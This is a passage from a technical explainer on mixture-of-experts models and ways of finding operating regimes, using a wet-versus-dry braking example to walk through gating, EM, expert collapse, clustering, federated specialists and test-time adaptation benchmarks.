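This is Bayes' rule, with the gate weight as the prior probability of the expert. Suppose a car stops in 48 m, the dry expert predicts 29.1 m with a gate weight of 0.8, the wet expert predicts 51.0 m with a gate weight of 0.2, and σ is 6 m. Before the measurement, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the dry expert. The measured distance is 18.9 m from the dry expert's prediction and only 3 m from the wet expert's, which makes it about 126 times as probable under the wet expert. This changes the odds to a little over 31 to 1 in favour of the wet expert, so its responsibility is about 0.97.

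In gradient training, each expert moves towards the measured outcome by a step proportional to hₖ(y − fₖ). The wet expert's step is 0.97 × 3 = 2.9 units downwards and the dry expert's is 0.03 × 18.9 = 0.6 units upwards. Under the simpler loss, which uses the gate weights in place of the responsibilities, the dry expert's step would be 0.8 × 18.9 = 15.1 units, and wet stops would keep moving its predictions away from dry distances. The gate's scores also change, in proportion to hₖ − gₖ, which for this stop is 0.77 in favour of the wet expert.

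*Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993) replaced the small gradient steps with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two calculations. The expectation step uses the current model to compute each expert's responsibility for each example. The maximisation step refits each expert to the whole data set, weighting each example by that expert's responsibility for it, and refits the gate to predict the responsibilities from the input.

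With three recorded stops of 28, 40 and 48 m and the same starting values, the wet expert's responsibilities are about 0, 0.20 and 0.97. Its new prediction is the average of the three distances weighted by these responsibilities, about 47 m, and the dry expert's is about 34 m. The new gate weight for the wet expert is the average of its responsibilities, 0.39. The two steps repeat until the fit stops improving. No round worsens the fit to the training data, but poor starting values can lead to a poor solution.

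The stop at 40 m counts partly towards both experts because it lies almost midway between their predictions. Jordan and Jacobs point out that dividing data usually increases the variance of the estimates, and that letting an example belong to several regions reduces this increase. The effect resembles partial pooling, except that the amount of sharing varies from one example to the next. Their architecture also arranges gates in a tree, so one gate could separate wet from dry roads and others could subdivide each group.

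The responsibility of 0.97 depends on the measured distance, which is unknown when the car starts to brake. Jordan and Jacobs therefore call gₖ a prior probability, computed from the input alone, and hₖ a posterior probability, available once the outcome is known. A mixture can use only gₖ(x) to predict. If the gate receives only the speed, the trained mixture predicts 33.5 m, as the shared model does. Training has recovered both regimes, but the speed doesn't show which one the car is in. The mixture can still report an 80% chance of a distance near 29 m and a 20% chance of one near 51 m. These probabilities are more useful to a cautious braking system than the 33.5 m average, which fits neither road.

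### The gate's inputs

The gate needs an input correlated with whether the road is wet to do better. Suppose the wipers are on during 90% of wet stops and 10% of dry ones. With the wipers on, the probability of a wet road is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and the mixture predicts 44.3 m. With the wipers off, it predicts 29.7 m. Past outcomes can also help if regimes last for a while, since a driver who needed 48 m at the last junction is probably still on a wet road.

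An early experiment on spoken vowels shows how strongly the gate's inputs affect what the experts learn. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) used 1,494 recordings of ten vowels by 75 men, women and children. The experts received only the first two formants, the resonant frequencies that distinguish vowels. When the gate received the same two numbers, the mixture divided the recordings by tongue position, and one expert always handled the four front vowels. When the gate received the speaker's identity instead, the mixture divided the recordings roughly into men, women and children, although nobody had supplied those categories. In one typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and none of the children, and another handled 87% of the children and none of the men.

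Giving the gate the speaker's identity reduced the error on the training data from 13.9% to 4.6%. An ordinary network with one hidden layer improved more in absolute terms, from 21.8% to 6.2%, when Nowlan and Hinton gave it the identity as an extra input. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing the speaker, and the division into experts added less.

The mixture can be adapted quickly to a new speaker. Nowlan and Hinton used three labelled utterances to pick the best expert for each new speaker, then tested that expert on the speaker's other 17 utterances. The error was 6.4%, compared with 15.1% for a mixture whose gate received only the formants. They saw no straightforward way to adapt the single network as quickly.

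### Sparse expert layers in language models

Many current large language models are also called mixtures of experts, but their experts serve a different purpose. These models are usually transformers, which process text as tokens that pass through a stack of layers. A sparse expert layer replaces one large network with many small ones, and a gate inside the layer sends each token to only a few of them. If a layer has 64 experts and uses two per token, each token passes through about 3% of the layer's expert parameters. This design lets the model store far more parameters without a matching increase in the computation for each token.

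Each mixture-of-experts layer routes every token separately. A sentence of 20 tokens passing through 30 such layers involves 600 routing decisions, and neighbouring words can go to different experts. Wet roads last for hours and affect every stop in that time, but nothing in the design requires an expert to correspond to a condition that lasts so long.

The experts may still specialise by subject or context. Cui, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing*, summarise routing analyses of several large models and conclude that experts tend to specialise in languages, syntactic patterns or subsets of tokens, to a degree that varies with the routing settings. A document's language is a context in the sense used here, but a syntactic pattern usually isn't. Cui, Liu and Chen also describe an analysis of OLMoE, an open language model, that found strong specialisation, with some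 experts concentrating on particular parts of the training data. In models that handle images, some experts concentrate on certain visual categories, image resolutions or types of data, and others remain general.

These findings concern which tokens reach which expert. An expert that receives most of the legal text may hold legal knowledge, or it may handle long sentences, which are common in legal text. Disabling the expert and measuring the loss on different subjects would help distinguish these two possibilities.

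Language-model experiments by Seto and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence. Splitting a model into specialist copies still helped slightly when the model already had sparse expert layers, so token-level routing had apparently not captured all the benefit of specialising on whole documents. But the copies also added parameters, so the result doesn't show how much the original experts had specialised by subject.

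### Collapse onto one expert

A gate trained jointly with its experts can end up sending nearly all inputs to one of them. If one expert predicts slightly better early in training, the gate gives it more weight. The extra weight gives that expert larger updates, which improve it further, while the others receive little training and fall behind.

Unused experts are not always a problem. In their original experiments, Jacobs and colleagues trained mixtures of four or eight simple experts to distinguish four vowels, and in every run all but two or three experts ended with weights close to zero. Two or three were enough because the vowels formed two overlapping pairs. The mixtures classified 90% of the test recordings correctly, as did ordinary networks of similar size, but needed only about half as many passes through the training data.

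Nowlan and Hinton attribute part of their mixtures' success on new speakers to this pruning, since the final mixture often effectively used fewer than half of its original parameters. Collapse is a failure when the regimes need different predictors but one expert handles them all.

The most common remedy adds a term to the loss that penalises uneven use of the experts. Cui and colleagues describe a version that averages each expert's gate weight over a batch, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. The penalty is zero when the averages are equal, and about 1.7 when four experts have averages of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

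Equal use is a reasonable aim when the experts run on separate processors, because an idle processor wastes money. It suits operating regimes less well, because they are seldom equally common. If 80% of stops are dry and 20% are wet, a gate that separates them perfectly gives the two experts average weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and incurs a penalty of 0.6. With 1,000 stops, the gate would have to send 300 dry stops to the wet expert along with its 200 wet ones to bring the penalty to zero. That expert would then learn to predict about 38 m, which is 13 m too short for a wet road. A small coefficient on the penalty limits this distortion but also weakens the protection against collapse.

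Balancing can also make experts redundant. If every expert has to handle an equal share of ordinary text, each one needs its own copy of common skills such as grammar. DeepSeekMoE, a language-model design, addresses this with shared experts that process every token, so the others can learn rarer skills.

Another remedy is a supervised warm-up, in which the gate first learns to predict known regime labels and the system then continues training without them. This requires labels for at least part of the training data, and the gate may stop dividing inputs by regime once the labels are gone.

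Nowlan and Hinton trained their experts in stages. They first trained three experts with a gate that received only the category of the speaker (man, woman or child). They then copied these experts, gave the gate the speaker's range of formant frequencies as well, and continued training so that the copies could specialise further. The error on new speakers was 6.2%, compared with 16.1% for a single network that received both cues. However, the training procedure is longer, and the designer must know which cue to introduce first. Seto and colleagues instead trained copies on clusters fixed beforehand, which prevents collapse during training because no gate decides which data each copy receives.

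### Two experiments with switching regimes

Two studies published in August 2026 tested mixtures on artificial sequences that switch between known regimes. In the first, *More Experts, Worse Dynamics*, Pandey (2026) built sequences from 500 steps of a chaotic process, 500 steps of a regular oscillation and 300 steps dominated by noise. Pandey compared one linear state-space model with a mixture of four on predicting the next value. These models carry a hidden state forward by multiplying it at each step by a set of learned numbers, called the transition operator.

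Training included several measures to keep the mixture from collapsing onto one expert. During the first 15 of 150 passes through the data, the gate also learned from the true regime labels, whose influence declined to zero. The loss included two terms that encouraged balanced use of the experts and one that rewarded differences between them. The gate still sent most time steps in all three regimes to the same expert, with brief exceptions around the regime boundaries.

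Over five runs, the average normalised error was 0.0283 for the mixture and 0.0258 for the single model, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1. Despite the paper's title, this is weak evidence that the mixture is worse. The mixture had the lower error in two of the five runs, and a difference this large would arise by chance about half the time if the two were equally good (p = 0.53). There is clearer evidence that the mixture was less reliable, because its error varied about ten times as much between runs.

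Pandey also trained the gate with regime labels throughout. The mixture's error was then 0.0229, compared with 0.0200 for the single model. It fell by 65% in the chaotic regime, but rose by 65% in the oscillating one and by 17% in the noisy one. Pandey concludes that even perfect routing doesn't help, but the gate used only two experts for the three regimes, so the mixture never had a specialist for each.

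The mixture's design provides another explanation. A standard mixture averages the experts' predictions, whereas Pandey's averages their transition operators and uses the result to make one prediction. Pandey proves that averaging two oscillations of different frequency produces one that decays faster than either. For example, two operators might each retain 95% of an oscillation's size at every step but rotate it by angles that differ by 90 degrees. Their equally weighted average retains only 67% per step. After ten steps, either operator alone retains 60% of the oscillation's original size, and the average retains 2%.

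Such damping can lower the measured error on a chaotic sequence, because a smooth prediction avoids large misses. In one comparison, the mixture's squared error in the chaotic regime was 61% lower than the single model's, although its predictions had lost the fine structure of the process. When Pandey averaged the predictions instead of the operators, the error fell from 0.084 to 0.071 under the same conditions, but both mixtures were still worse than the single model. The study therefore shows the risks of averaging operators and relying on a short warm-up, but it is weaker evidence about mixtures in general.

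Rajabi and Salehi (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Context-aware Gated Convex Mixtures of LSTM Experts for Nonlinear System Identification*. Their experts were LSTMs, networks with an internal memory for sequences. They used a standard artificial benchmark in which each output depends on roughly the last ten inputs and outputs, and created regimes by periodically changing the coefficients of its equation.

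They compared two ways of weighting the experts. The first is an error-driven rule that lowers the weight of experts that have recently made large errors, by an amount that depends on a hand-chosen step size. The second uses a small gate network to compute the weights from recent inputs and outputs. Because the gate receives past outcomes, it can recognise a regime by its behaviour, much as the driver can infer that the road is wet from how the car last braked.

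In one experiment, Rajabi and Salehi trained all the experts on data from every regime. In the other, they trained each expert on its own regime, then froze the experts so that only the weighting differed. The table gives the mean squared error, in thousandths, over the whole test sequence and in short windows after each switch.

| Experts | Weighting | Overall error | Error after switches |
|---|---|---|---|
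| Trained on all regimes | Error-driven | 1.97 | 4.07 |
| Trained on all regimes | Gate | 1.67 | 3.23 |
| One regime each, frozen | Error-driven | 8.18 | 8.53 |
| One regime each, frozen | Gate | 1.61 | 3.27 |

With frozen specialists, the gate's overall error was one fifth that of the error-driven rule. The gate's advantage was small when the experts were trained on all regimes. Rajabi and Salehi attribute this to such experts becoming generalists. The choice of weights makes little difference if every expert predicts tolerably in every regime.

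However, the gate did almost equally well with both kinds of expert (1.61 and 1.67), and slightly worse with the specialists after switches. The fivefold advantage arises because the error-driven rule did much worse with specialists. A system with a good gate gained almost nothing from specialisation. Rajabi and Salehi explain the rule's failure by its slowness, since it can react only after errors have occurred. But a rule that was merely slow would do badly after a switch and then recover, whereas this rule's error was almost as high overall as just after switches. Perhaps the regimes changed too often for it to settle, or the step size suited the specialists poorly.

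The study reports errors without margins of uncertainty. It also compares a mixture against a single LSTM only on data without regime changes, so it can't show whether splitting the model was worthwhile.

### Experts for components of a shift

In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2023), Li and colleagues made an early case for using sparse experts to address distribution shift. They added experts to an image transformer, with each expert responsible for a group of similar visual attributes, so that the model could use regularities from its training data on images from new domains.

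More recent work often starts from a known context. Cui and colleagues describe RingMoE, a large model for satellite images with separate experts for different kinds of sensor and shared experts for what the sensors have in common. A satellite archive normally records which sensor took each image, so this division doesn't have to be discovered. Of the 57 papers they survey, fewer deal with change over time than with recognising what a single image shows.

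In *GraphMETRO*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2023) gave each expert one component of a shift instead of one regime. Their data are graphs, such as web pages connected by links. They chose several ways of altering a graph, including removing links at random and adding noise to the descriptions of its nodes, and assigned an expert to each. The expert for missing links learns to give a graph with links removed the same representation that a reference model gives the intact graph. At prediction time, a gate estimates which alterations affect the graph and combines the corresponding experts.

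This reduces the number of experts needed when conditions can occur together. Five conditions that may each be present or absent make 32 combinations. Treating each combination as a separate regime would require 32 specialists, while this approach requires only five component experts and the reference model.

The method also avoids the problem of missing regime labels. The training program makes the alterations itself, so they can serve as labels for training the gate directly. Wu and colleagues blocked the prediction loss from influencing the gate, which removes the feedback that leads to collapse. The gates identified the alterations with 92.4% and 93.8% accuracy on the two data sets for which they report it.

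On WebKB, where the model classifies web pages from universities outside its training data, accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 24.6% for the best rival method and 14.3% for ordinary training. The other improvements were much smaller. On Twitch, where the model predicts which users stream adult content and the shift is in the users' language, the score rose from 51.3 to 53.5 on a scale where guessing gives 50. On two data sets of sentences, the gains over the best rival were 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points.

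Wu and colleagues also trained a single model on the same altered graphs, which is a fairer test of whether separate experts help. On artificial shifts, the experts did better than the single model or about equally well in most cases. One of the larger gains was 5.9%, for film-collaboration graphs with noisy node descriptions. The experts had more parameters in total, so part of the advantage may come from extra capacity.

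Training computation grows with the square of K, because each altered copy of the data passes through every expert. With five alterations, six versions of each graph pass through six experts, including the reference model, which makes 36 passes where an ordinary model needs one. Someone also has to guess the relevant alterations in advance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether the components their gate finds in real data are the true ones.

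The approach is also limited to shifts that change the inputs but not the correct answer. Water on the road changes the stopping distance but not the speed reading, so an expert that restores altered speed readings would not improve predictions of stopping distance on wet roads.

### When experts correspond to regimes

Whether a gate can discover regimes depends first on how far apart their outcomes are relative to the noise. Wet and dry stopping distances differ by 21.8 m on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6 m, so one measured distance usually shows whether the road was wet. The average distances for the two kinds of dry asphalt differ by only 1.5 m, so a stop equal to the longer average raises the probability of that surface from 50% to only 50.8%. Separate predictors would still be slightly more accurate with enough data, as the two-regime rule showed, but responsibilities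 this close to equal give the experts almost no basis for specializing. A gate would need regime labels or an input that identifies the asphalt.

A clear difference in outcomes between regimes is enough to separate the experts during training, but choosing between them at prediction time requires gate inputs that indicate the current regime. Speaker identity did this for the vowel recordings, and recent inputs and outputs did it for the LSTM experts. Inputs irrelevant to the regime can lead the gate to a division unrelated to operating conditions, as when the vowel mixture sorted recordings by tongue position. A mixture divided this way may predict well, but there is no guarantee that any of its experts will suit a particular condition.

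Known regime labels make the task much easier, but they also remove much of the reason for joint training. A developer who has them can train each specialist on its own regime and fit the gate afterwards, as Rajabi and Salehi did. Joint training is most attractive when the regimes are unlabelled, but then it works only if outcomes differ greatly between regimes and the inputs are informative.

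## Finding regimes by clustering the data

A mixture of experts searches for regimes while it trains. A developer can also divide the data first and then train one specialist for each group, as Seto and colleagues did with their 16 clusters of web text. This works only if the data come from a limited number of recurring conditions (premise 1) and a clustering method can find them. The groups the method finds depend largely on whether it compares the inputs, the errors of candidate models, or settings that the machine records.

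### Clustering on inputs

The most common method is k-means. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, K, and K starting centres. The algorithm assigns every data point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until no assignment changes.

For five stops from 8, 11, 12, 28 and 31 m/s, the procedure might start with centres at 8 and 11. In the first round, only the 8 m/s stop is closest to the first centre, and the second centre moves to 20.5, the mean of the other four. In the second round, the stops from 11 and 12 m/s join the first cluster, and the centres move to 10.3 and 29.5. After that, nothing changes. No step can increase the total squared distance between the points and their centres, so the procedure always ends. Poor starting centres can produce a poor division, so analysts usually run the procedure several times with different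 starting centres and keep the best result.

The two clusters correspond to driving in town and on the open road, and they carry no information about friction. If 20% of stops are wet at every speed, each cluster has the same mix of wet and dry stops as the whole data set. The town specialist predicts 8.4 m for a stop from 10 m/s, which is 4.4 m too short on a wet road. The open-road specialist predicts 75.4 m for a stop from 30 m/s, which is 39 m too short on a wet road. A shared model that takes speed as an input makes the same predictions and learns from all the data.

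Adding inputs helps only if they are related to friction and the distance measure gives them enough weight. For example, a wiper setting coded as 0 or 1 would add very little to the distance between two data points compared with a 20 m/s difference in speed. Rescaling every input to the same variance removes this imbalance, but it also gives irrelevant inputs as much weight as relevant ones.

Text is a more favourable case, because a document's words reveal its subject. In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) represented documents by their word frequencies and grouped them with a version of k-means that keeps clusters about equal in size. They then continued training a separate copy of a language model on each cluster. To predict the next word, they weighted the copies by how close the text so far was to each cluster centre.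 These specialists did better than a single model trained with the same amount of computation. The method worked only when the clusters were meaningful, and the best number of clusters rose with the amount of training data. The later work by Seto and colleagues kept the basic design and added a way to calculate how long to train the copies together before separating them.

Inputs can also be described by which units they activate in a trained network. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) uses networks of ReLU units, each of which either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear function. Inputs with similar patterns are therefore processed by similar linear functions, which makes the patterns a natural basis for regimes with a linear model in each.

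A deep network has far too many patterns of active units to use directly, so Cheng and colleagues first train a wide network with a single hidden layer to imitate it. They record which of the wide network's hidden units are active for each input, as a string of zeros and ones, and cluster these strings. They then fix the cluster assignments, fit one linear model per cluster, and weight the models' predictions by how close an input's pattern is to each cluster's centre. If a cluster in tabular data has too few examples, they generate artificial ones and label them with the deep network.

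Fixing the assignment before training the experts removes the feedback that can make a jointly trained gate collapse onto one expert. The main aim, though, is a model that people can read, and the best opaque models still predicted more accurately on tabular data. The clusters matched the true boundaries more closely than those of two earlier methods in a test with five known regimes, but the published comparison shows only one artificial data set. The approach wouldn't help with braking, because the activation pattern depends only on the input. A network that receives only the speed has the same pattern for a wet and a dry stop from 20 m/s.

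### Clustering on errors

A method has to compare distances as well as speeds to separate wet from dry stops. Error-based assignment starts with K candidate models, assigns each example to the model that predicts it best, refits each model to its assigned examples, and repeats the last two steps. It resembles expectation-maximisation, except that each example belongs entirely to one model.

In the earlier example of three stops from 20 m/s, which took 28, 40 and 48 m, suppose the candidate dry model predicts 29.1 m and the wet one 51.0 m. The 28 m stop goes to the dry model and the 48 m stop to the wet one. The 40 m stop is 10.9 m from the dry prediction and 11.0 m from the wet one, so it goes to the dry model. Refitting changes the predictions to 34 and 48 m, and the assignments stay the same. Expectation-maximisation gave almost the same predictions in its first round, but it divided the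 40 m stop between the two experts.

A single stop is often too noisy to assign reliably to a road condition. From 20 m/s, the true stopping distances under the two conditions are almost 22 m apart, and noise of 6 m puts about 3% of stops closer to the wrong one. From 10 m/s, the distances are only 5.5 m apart, and 32% of stops are closer to the wrong one. If ten stops from the same journey share a road condition, the method can add up their errors for each condition and assign the whole journey at once. This lowers the share of wrong assignments at 10 m/s to about 8%.

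In federated learning, many devices or institutions, called clients, train a model together without sharing their data. *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (Ghosh, Chung and colleagues, 2020) assigns all of a client's data to the same cluster. Its Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm keeps K models on a central server. In each round, the server sends all K models to the participating clients. Each client picks the model with the smallest loss on its own data and computes an update for it. The server then averages the updates for each model separately.

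Ghosh and colleagues prove that, for linear regression and for losses with a single well-defined minimum, the models converge close to the right answers if the clusters differ enough and the starting models are already fairly good. The second condition matters because if one starting model is better than the others for every client, all the clients choose it and the remaining models never receive an update. A practical remedy is to start several times from different random models.

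Error-based assignment can find concept shift, which clustering on inputs can find only if the inputs reveal the context. But it needs outcomes to calculate the errors, so, like a mixture of experts, it needs other information to choose a model before the car has stopped.

### Recorded operating settings

Sometimes the data include the operating settings that identify the regime. A well-known example comes from C-MAPSS, a NASA program that simulates a turbofan engine. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, 2008) used it to generate records of engines wearing out until they fail. The task is to predict how many flights an engine has left. For every flight, the data contain three operating settings (altitude, Mach number and throttle position) and 21 sensor readings.

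In two of the four published data sets, the flights come from six combinations of these three settings. The recorded values scatter only slightly around each combination, so k-means on the settings recovers the six conditions almost perfectly. Clustering on the raw sensor readings would find much the same groups, because a compressor temperature can differ by tens of degrees between sea level and cruising altitude, while wear changes it by only a few.

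Premise 1 holds here because the simulation was written with six recurring conditions. Analysts still commonly train one model on all the data instead of six specialists. They first rescale each sensor reading by subtracting its average within the same operating condition and dividing by the standard deviation there, which removes the effect of altitude and leaves the effect of wear. Another reason to use one model is that wear shows up as a trend over an engine's whole history. An engine changes condition from one flight to the next, so a specialist for one condition would get only about a sixth of that history.

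In one of the two sets, some engines fail through wear in the compressor and others through wear in the fan. The settings don't reveal this difference, because both kinds of engine fly in all six conditions. Recorded settings make clustering easy only for the regimes they describe, so a developer who wanted a specialist for each kind of wear would have to tell the engines apart by how their sensor readings change over time.

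### How many clusters

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance and can't determine it from its own objective. The total squared distance keeps falling as K rises, and reaches zero when every point is its own centre. One common alternative is the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of the clusters with the distances between them:

DB = (1/K)·Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ (Sᵢ + Sⱼ)/dᵢⱼ

Here Sᵢ is the average distance of the points in cluster i from their centre, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of clusters i and j. Lower values of the index are better. Suppose town speeds are spread evenly between 8 and 12 m/s and open-road speeds between 28 and 32 m/s. Two clusters then have centres at 10 and 30, each with Sᵢ = 1, so the index is (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1. Splitting the town cluster in half raises the index to about 0.36.

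The index correctly identifies two groups of speeds, and a value of 0.1 indicates excellent separation. But these are the same two clusters that did not help predict wet stops. Such indices measure how compact the groups are, whereas a regime, as defined here, depends on the error of its predictor.

Error-based assignment has the opposite weakness: it can find regimes in noise. If all stops from 20 m/s are dry, with an average of 29.1 m and noise of 6 m, two candidate models will split them into short and long stops and predict about 24.3 and 33.9 m. The typical error on the training data falls from 6 to 3.6 m, although there is only one regime. For a new stop, nothing indicates which model to use, and a router that guesses has a typical error of 7.7 m. The safest criterion is therefore the error of the complete system on held-out data, with the router using only the information it will have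 in deployment.

With too few clusters, some specialists cover conditions that need different predictions, so they have to compromise as a single shared model would. With too many, each specialist has less data. Cheng and colleagues quantify the second problem in a theoretical analysis under simplified assumptions, including known regimes and exactly linear relations within them. In their analysis, the best regime's score must exceed the runner-up's by a margin proportional to √(2 log(K − 1)), where K is the number of regimes, to ensure that small disturbances of the input don't change its regime. This margin less than doubles between 5 and 150 regimes. The weakest effect that the local models can reliably detect grows faster. If the regimes share the examples equally, it grows with √K and is 5.5 times as large with 150 regimes as with 5.

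Cheng and colleagues used 150 regimes for a data set of Californian house prices, the most in any of their experiments. They also trained a simple linear classifier to reproduce the regime assignments, which it did almost perfectly on four of the six data sets and less well on the house prices. This weaker result matters more for a method meant to be readable than for one that only has to predict.

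Extra clusters do less harm if they are near-duplicates, because an input routed to the wrong one still gets almost the same prediction. The main drawbacks are then that each specialist has less training data and that the extra models take up storage. Merging similar specialists can reverse both.

### Adding specialists as conditions appear

The methods so far divide a fixed dataset. A system that runs for years may encounter conditions that were not in that dataset, so it must be able to add clusters. If premise 1 is true, the number of clusters should eventually stop growing, because most new data will come from conditions the system has already encountered.

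*Shift Happens* (Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a federated system of this kind called ShiftEx. It begins with one model for all clients and processes the data in successive time windows. Each client passes its new data through a network, compares the resulting internal features with those from the previous window, and flags a shift if the statistical difference is too large. The server groups the affected clients with k-means and uses the Davies–Bouldin index to choose the number of groups.

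The server also keeps a summary of the features each specialist was trained on. If a group's features are close enough to a specialist's summary, the group's clients use that specialist and train it further. Otherwise the server copies the original model and trains the copy on the group's data. Groups below a minimum size don't get their own specialist, and their clients only fine-tune an existing model locally. The server merges specialists whose parameters have become nearly the same.

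Bhope and colleagues tested ShiftEx with 50 clients on satellite images and 200 on each of four other image data sets, changing the distribution for half of the clients in each window. Among the other methods tested, FedDrift, which assigns clients to models according to their losses, did best on all five data sets in the last window. In that window, ShiftEx's best accuracy was 66.1% on satellite images, compared with 54.1% for FedDrift. On artificially degraded photographs ShiftEx reached 59.9% and FedDrift 51.4%, and on handwritten characters 66.4% and 60.5%.

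This doesn't show that features are generally a better basis for clustering than errors. Bhope and colleagues studied only covariate and label shift, where the relevant changes appear in the features or the label counts. They set concept shift aside because detecting it usually requires labels or expert knowledge. The two systems also differ in other ways, including how they balance the classes during training.

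The number of specialists is more relevant to premise 1. On satellite images there were five specialists after five windows, counting the initial one, and on degraded photographs there were six after six. We would expect this if every window brought a new condition and none came back, and the windows in these two data sets were designed to come from different distributions. On images of clothing, the clients moved to new specialists, gathered around one of them for two windows and then spread out again, so the system did reuse earlier models. On degraded versions of small photographs, it stopped at two specialists. Bhope and colleagues list growth in the number of specialists under extreme variety as a limitation.

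### Adapting to conditions that return

ShiftEx trains its specialists on labelled data, which a deployed model rarely receives. Test-time adaptation updates a model from unlabelled inputs alone. A simple method, TENT, adjusts a small set of parameters to make the model's predictions on the current batch more confident. This tends to help if most predictions are right, but it also reinforces confident mistakes.

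Researchers mostly tested such methods on sequences in which each condition appeared once. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) pointed out that a surveillance camera films in the same lighting every day, and proposed tests in which conditions repeat. The paper ran an existing method, RoTTA, 20 times through CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage such as noise, blur, fog and compression. RoTTA had a lower error than the unadapted model for the first few passes, but its error then rose above that model's.

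One reason is that a single model carries its mistakes from one condition into the next. *ReservoirTTA* (2025) describes this as a random walk of the parameters. If every update adds independent noise, the variance of the parameters grows in proportion to the number of updates, and the model eventually leaves the region where adaptation works. Some methods prevent this by pulling the parameters back towards the original model after each update:

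θ_new = α·θ_updated + (1 − α)·θ_original

The variance then cannot exceed α²/(1 − α²) times the variance from one update. With α = 0.99, this limit equals the variance from about 49 updates without the pull. But the pull also erases what the model has learned about a condition, so the model has to adapt again whenever that condition returns.

ReservoirTTA stores a separate set of adapted parameters for each condition. It recognises conditions by their style, meaning low-level properties such as texture and contrast. To measure style, it runs each batch of images through a second, fixed network and records the logarithm of the variance of each feature in that network's early layers. These numbers form the batch's style vector.

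If a batch's style vector lies further than a threshold τ from every existing cluster centre, the method starts a new cluster. τ is a chosen quantile of the distances between the style vectors of ordinary batches in the training data, so a new condition must differ from the known ones by more than ordinary batches usually differ from each other. The developer sets only an upper limit on the number of clusters. As later batches arrive, the method also updates the centres using a random sample of past style vectors, so that the current condition doesn't dominate.

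Each new cluster starts with a copy of the stored parameters that give the most confident and varied predictions on the current batch. The method then updates only the parameters of the cluster nearest to each batch. To predict, it averages all the stored sets, with weights that depend on how far each cluster is from the batch in style. In these tests, one set usually gets nearly all the weight when the conditions are distinct, so the averaging has little effect. Storage stays small because each set contains only the adjustable parameters, a small part of the network.

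The method adds to existing adaptation methods, so each one can be tested with and without it. The table gives error rates in per cent on the first and twentieth visits to the same 15 kinds of damage. ImageNet-C applies the same kinds of damage to larger photographs with 1,000 classes. ETA skips unreliable images, and EATA also penalises departures from the original parameters. The simplified version of ROID used here also pulls the parameters back towards their original values.

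| Method and data | Alone, visit 1 | Alone, visit 20 | With reservoir, visit 1 | With reservoir, visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, CIFAR-10-C | 19.3 | 87.8 | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| ETA, CIFAR-10-C | 17.8 | 30.9 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| EATA, CIFAR-10-C | 17.5 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| EATA, ImageNet-C | 57.5 | 55.9 | 58.0 | 51.0 |
| ROID, ImageNet-C | 56.1 | 55.5 | 56.4 | 52.1 |

CIFAR-10-C has ten classes, so TENT's final error of 87.8% is close to the 90% expected from guessing. The reservoir prevents this collapse, although TENT's error still rose from 38.1% to 44.0% on a version with 100 classes. For methods that were already stable, the improvement is smaller and depends on conditions recurring. EATA did slightly worse with the reservoir than without it on the first visit to ImageNet-C, but was 4.9 points better with it by the twentieth.

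Most of the benefit comes from storing separate parameters. On the set with 100 classes, this alone lowered EATA's final error from 30.5% to 28.6%, and the rest of the method lowered it to 28.4%. Error levelled off once the maximum number of clusters reached about 16, which fits a test with 15 kinds of damage plus the original condition. The whole method takes about 30% more computing time than EATA.

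A further test on real weather was harder. A network trained on ordinary street scenes adapted to the fog, night, rain and snow images of ACDC, the collection on which a shared model had beaten specialists trained with labels. The network saw each condition ten times. The score is again the overlap between predicted and true regions, so higher is better. At night, the unadapted network scored 40.3. By the tenth visit, TENT had fallen to 34.1 alone and 38.5 with the reservoir. CoTTA, a more robust method, scored 39.9 alone and 40.2 with the reservoir, still below the unadapted network. A version with small added weight matrices reached 41.4, compared with 40.8 for the strongest rival, BECoTTA. In fog and rain, however, the reservoir added about 1.5 points to CoTTA.

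Finding a regime does not guarantee a good predictor for it. Recognizing the night scenes reliably would not by itself improve these scores, because a specialist that adapts without labels depends on the model's own predictions, and many of those are wrong in the dark.

### When conditions blend into each other

The 15 kinds of damage replace one another abruptly, which makes them easy to separate. With simplified ROID on the 100-class dataset, the choice among three clustering methods made no practical difference: final errors were between 27.80 and 27.84%, compared with 29.25% without clusters.

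The choice of clustering method made a large difference in the CCC (Continually Changing Corruptions) test, where one kind of damage gradually gives way to another. At the last reported point, simplified ROID had an error of 58.8% without clusters, 58.4% with ReservoirTTA's own clustering, 59.8% with an online version of k-means and 71.7% with a third method that forces the clusters to be of similar size. The small gain from ReservoirTTA's clustering is uncertain, because another table in *ReservoirTTA* gives 59.3% for what appear to be the same settings. When regimes have no clear boundaries, as on a drying road, dividing the data poorly can produce much more error than not dividing it at all.

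Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tested the reservoir on CCC with their own code. They compared it with two methods that keep no memory of separate conditions. The first restores the original model at fixed intervals. The second, their own, resets mainly the layers nearest the output, and only when the predictions concentrate on too few classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three difficulty levels.

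| Base method | Alone | With reservoir | With periodic reset | With adaptive reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 20.9 | 30.7 | 32.9 | 36.7 |
| EATA | 29.8 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| ROID | 34.3 | 35.2 | 35.1 | 38.8 |

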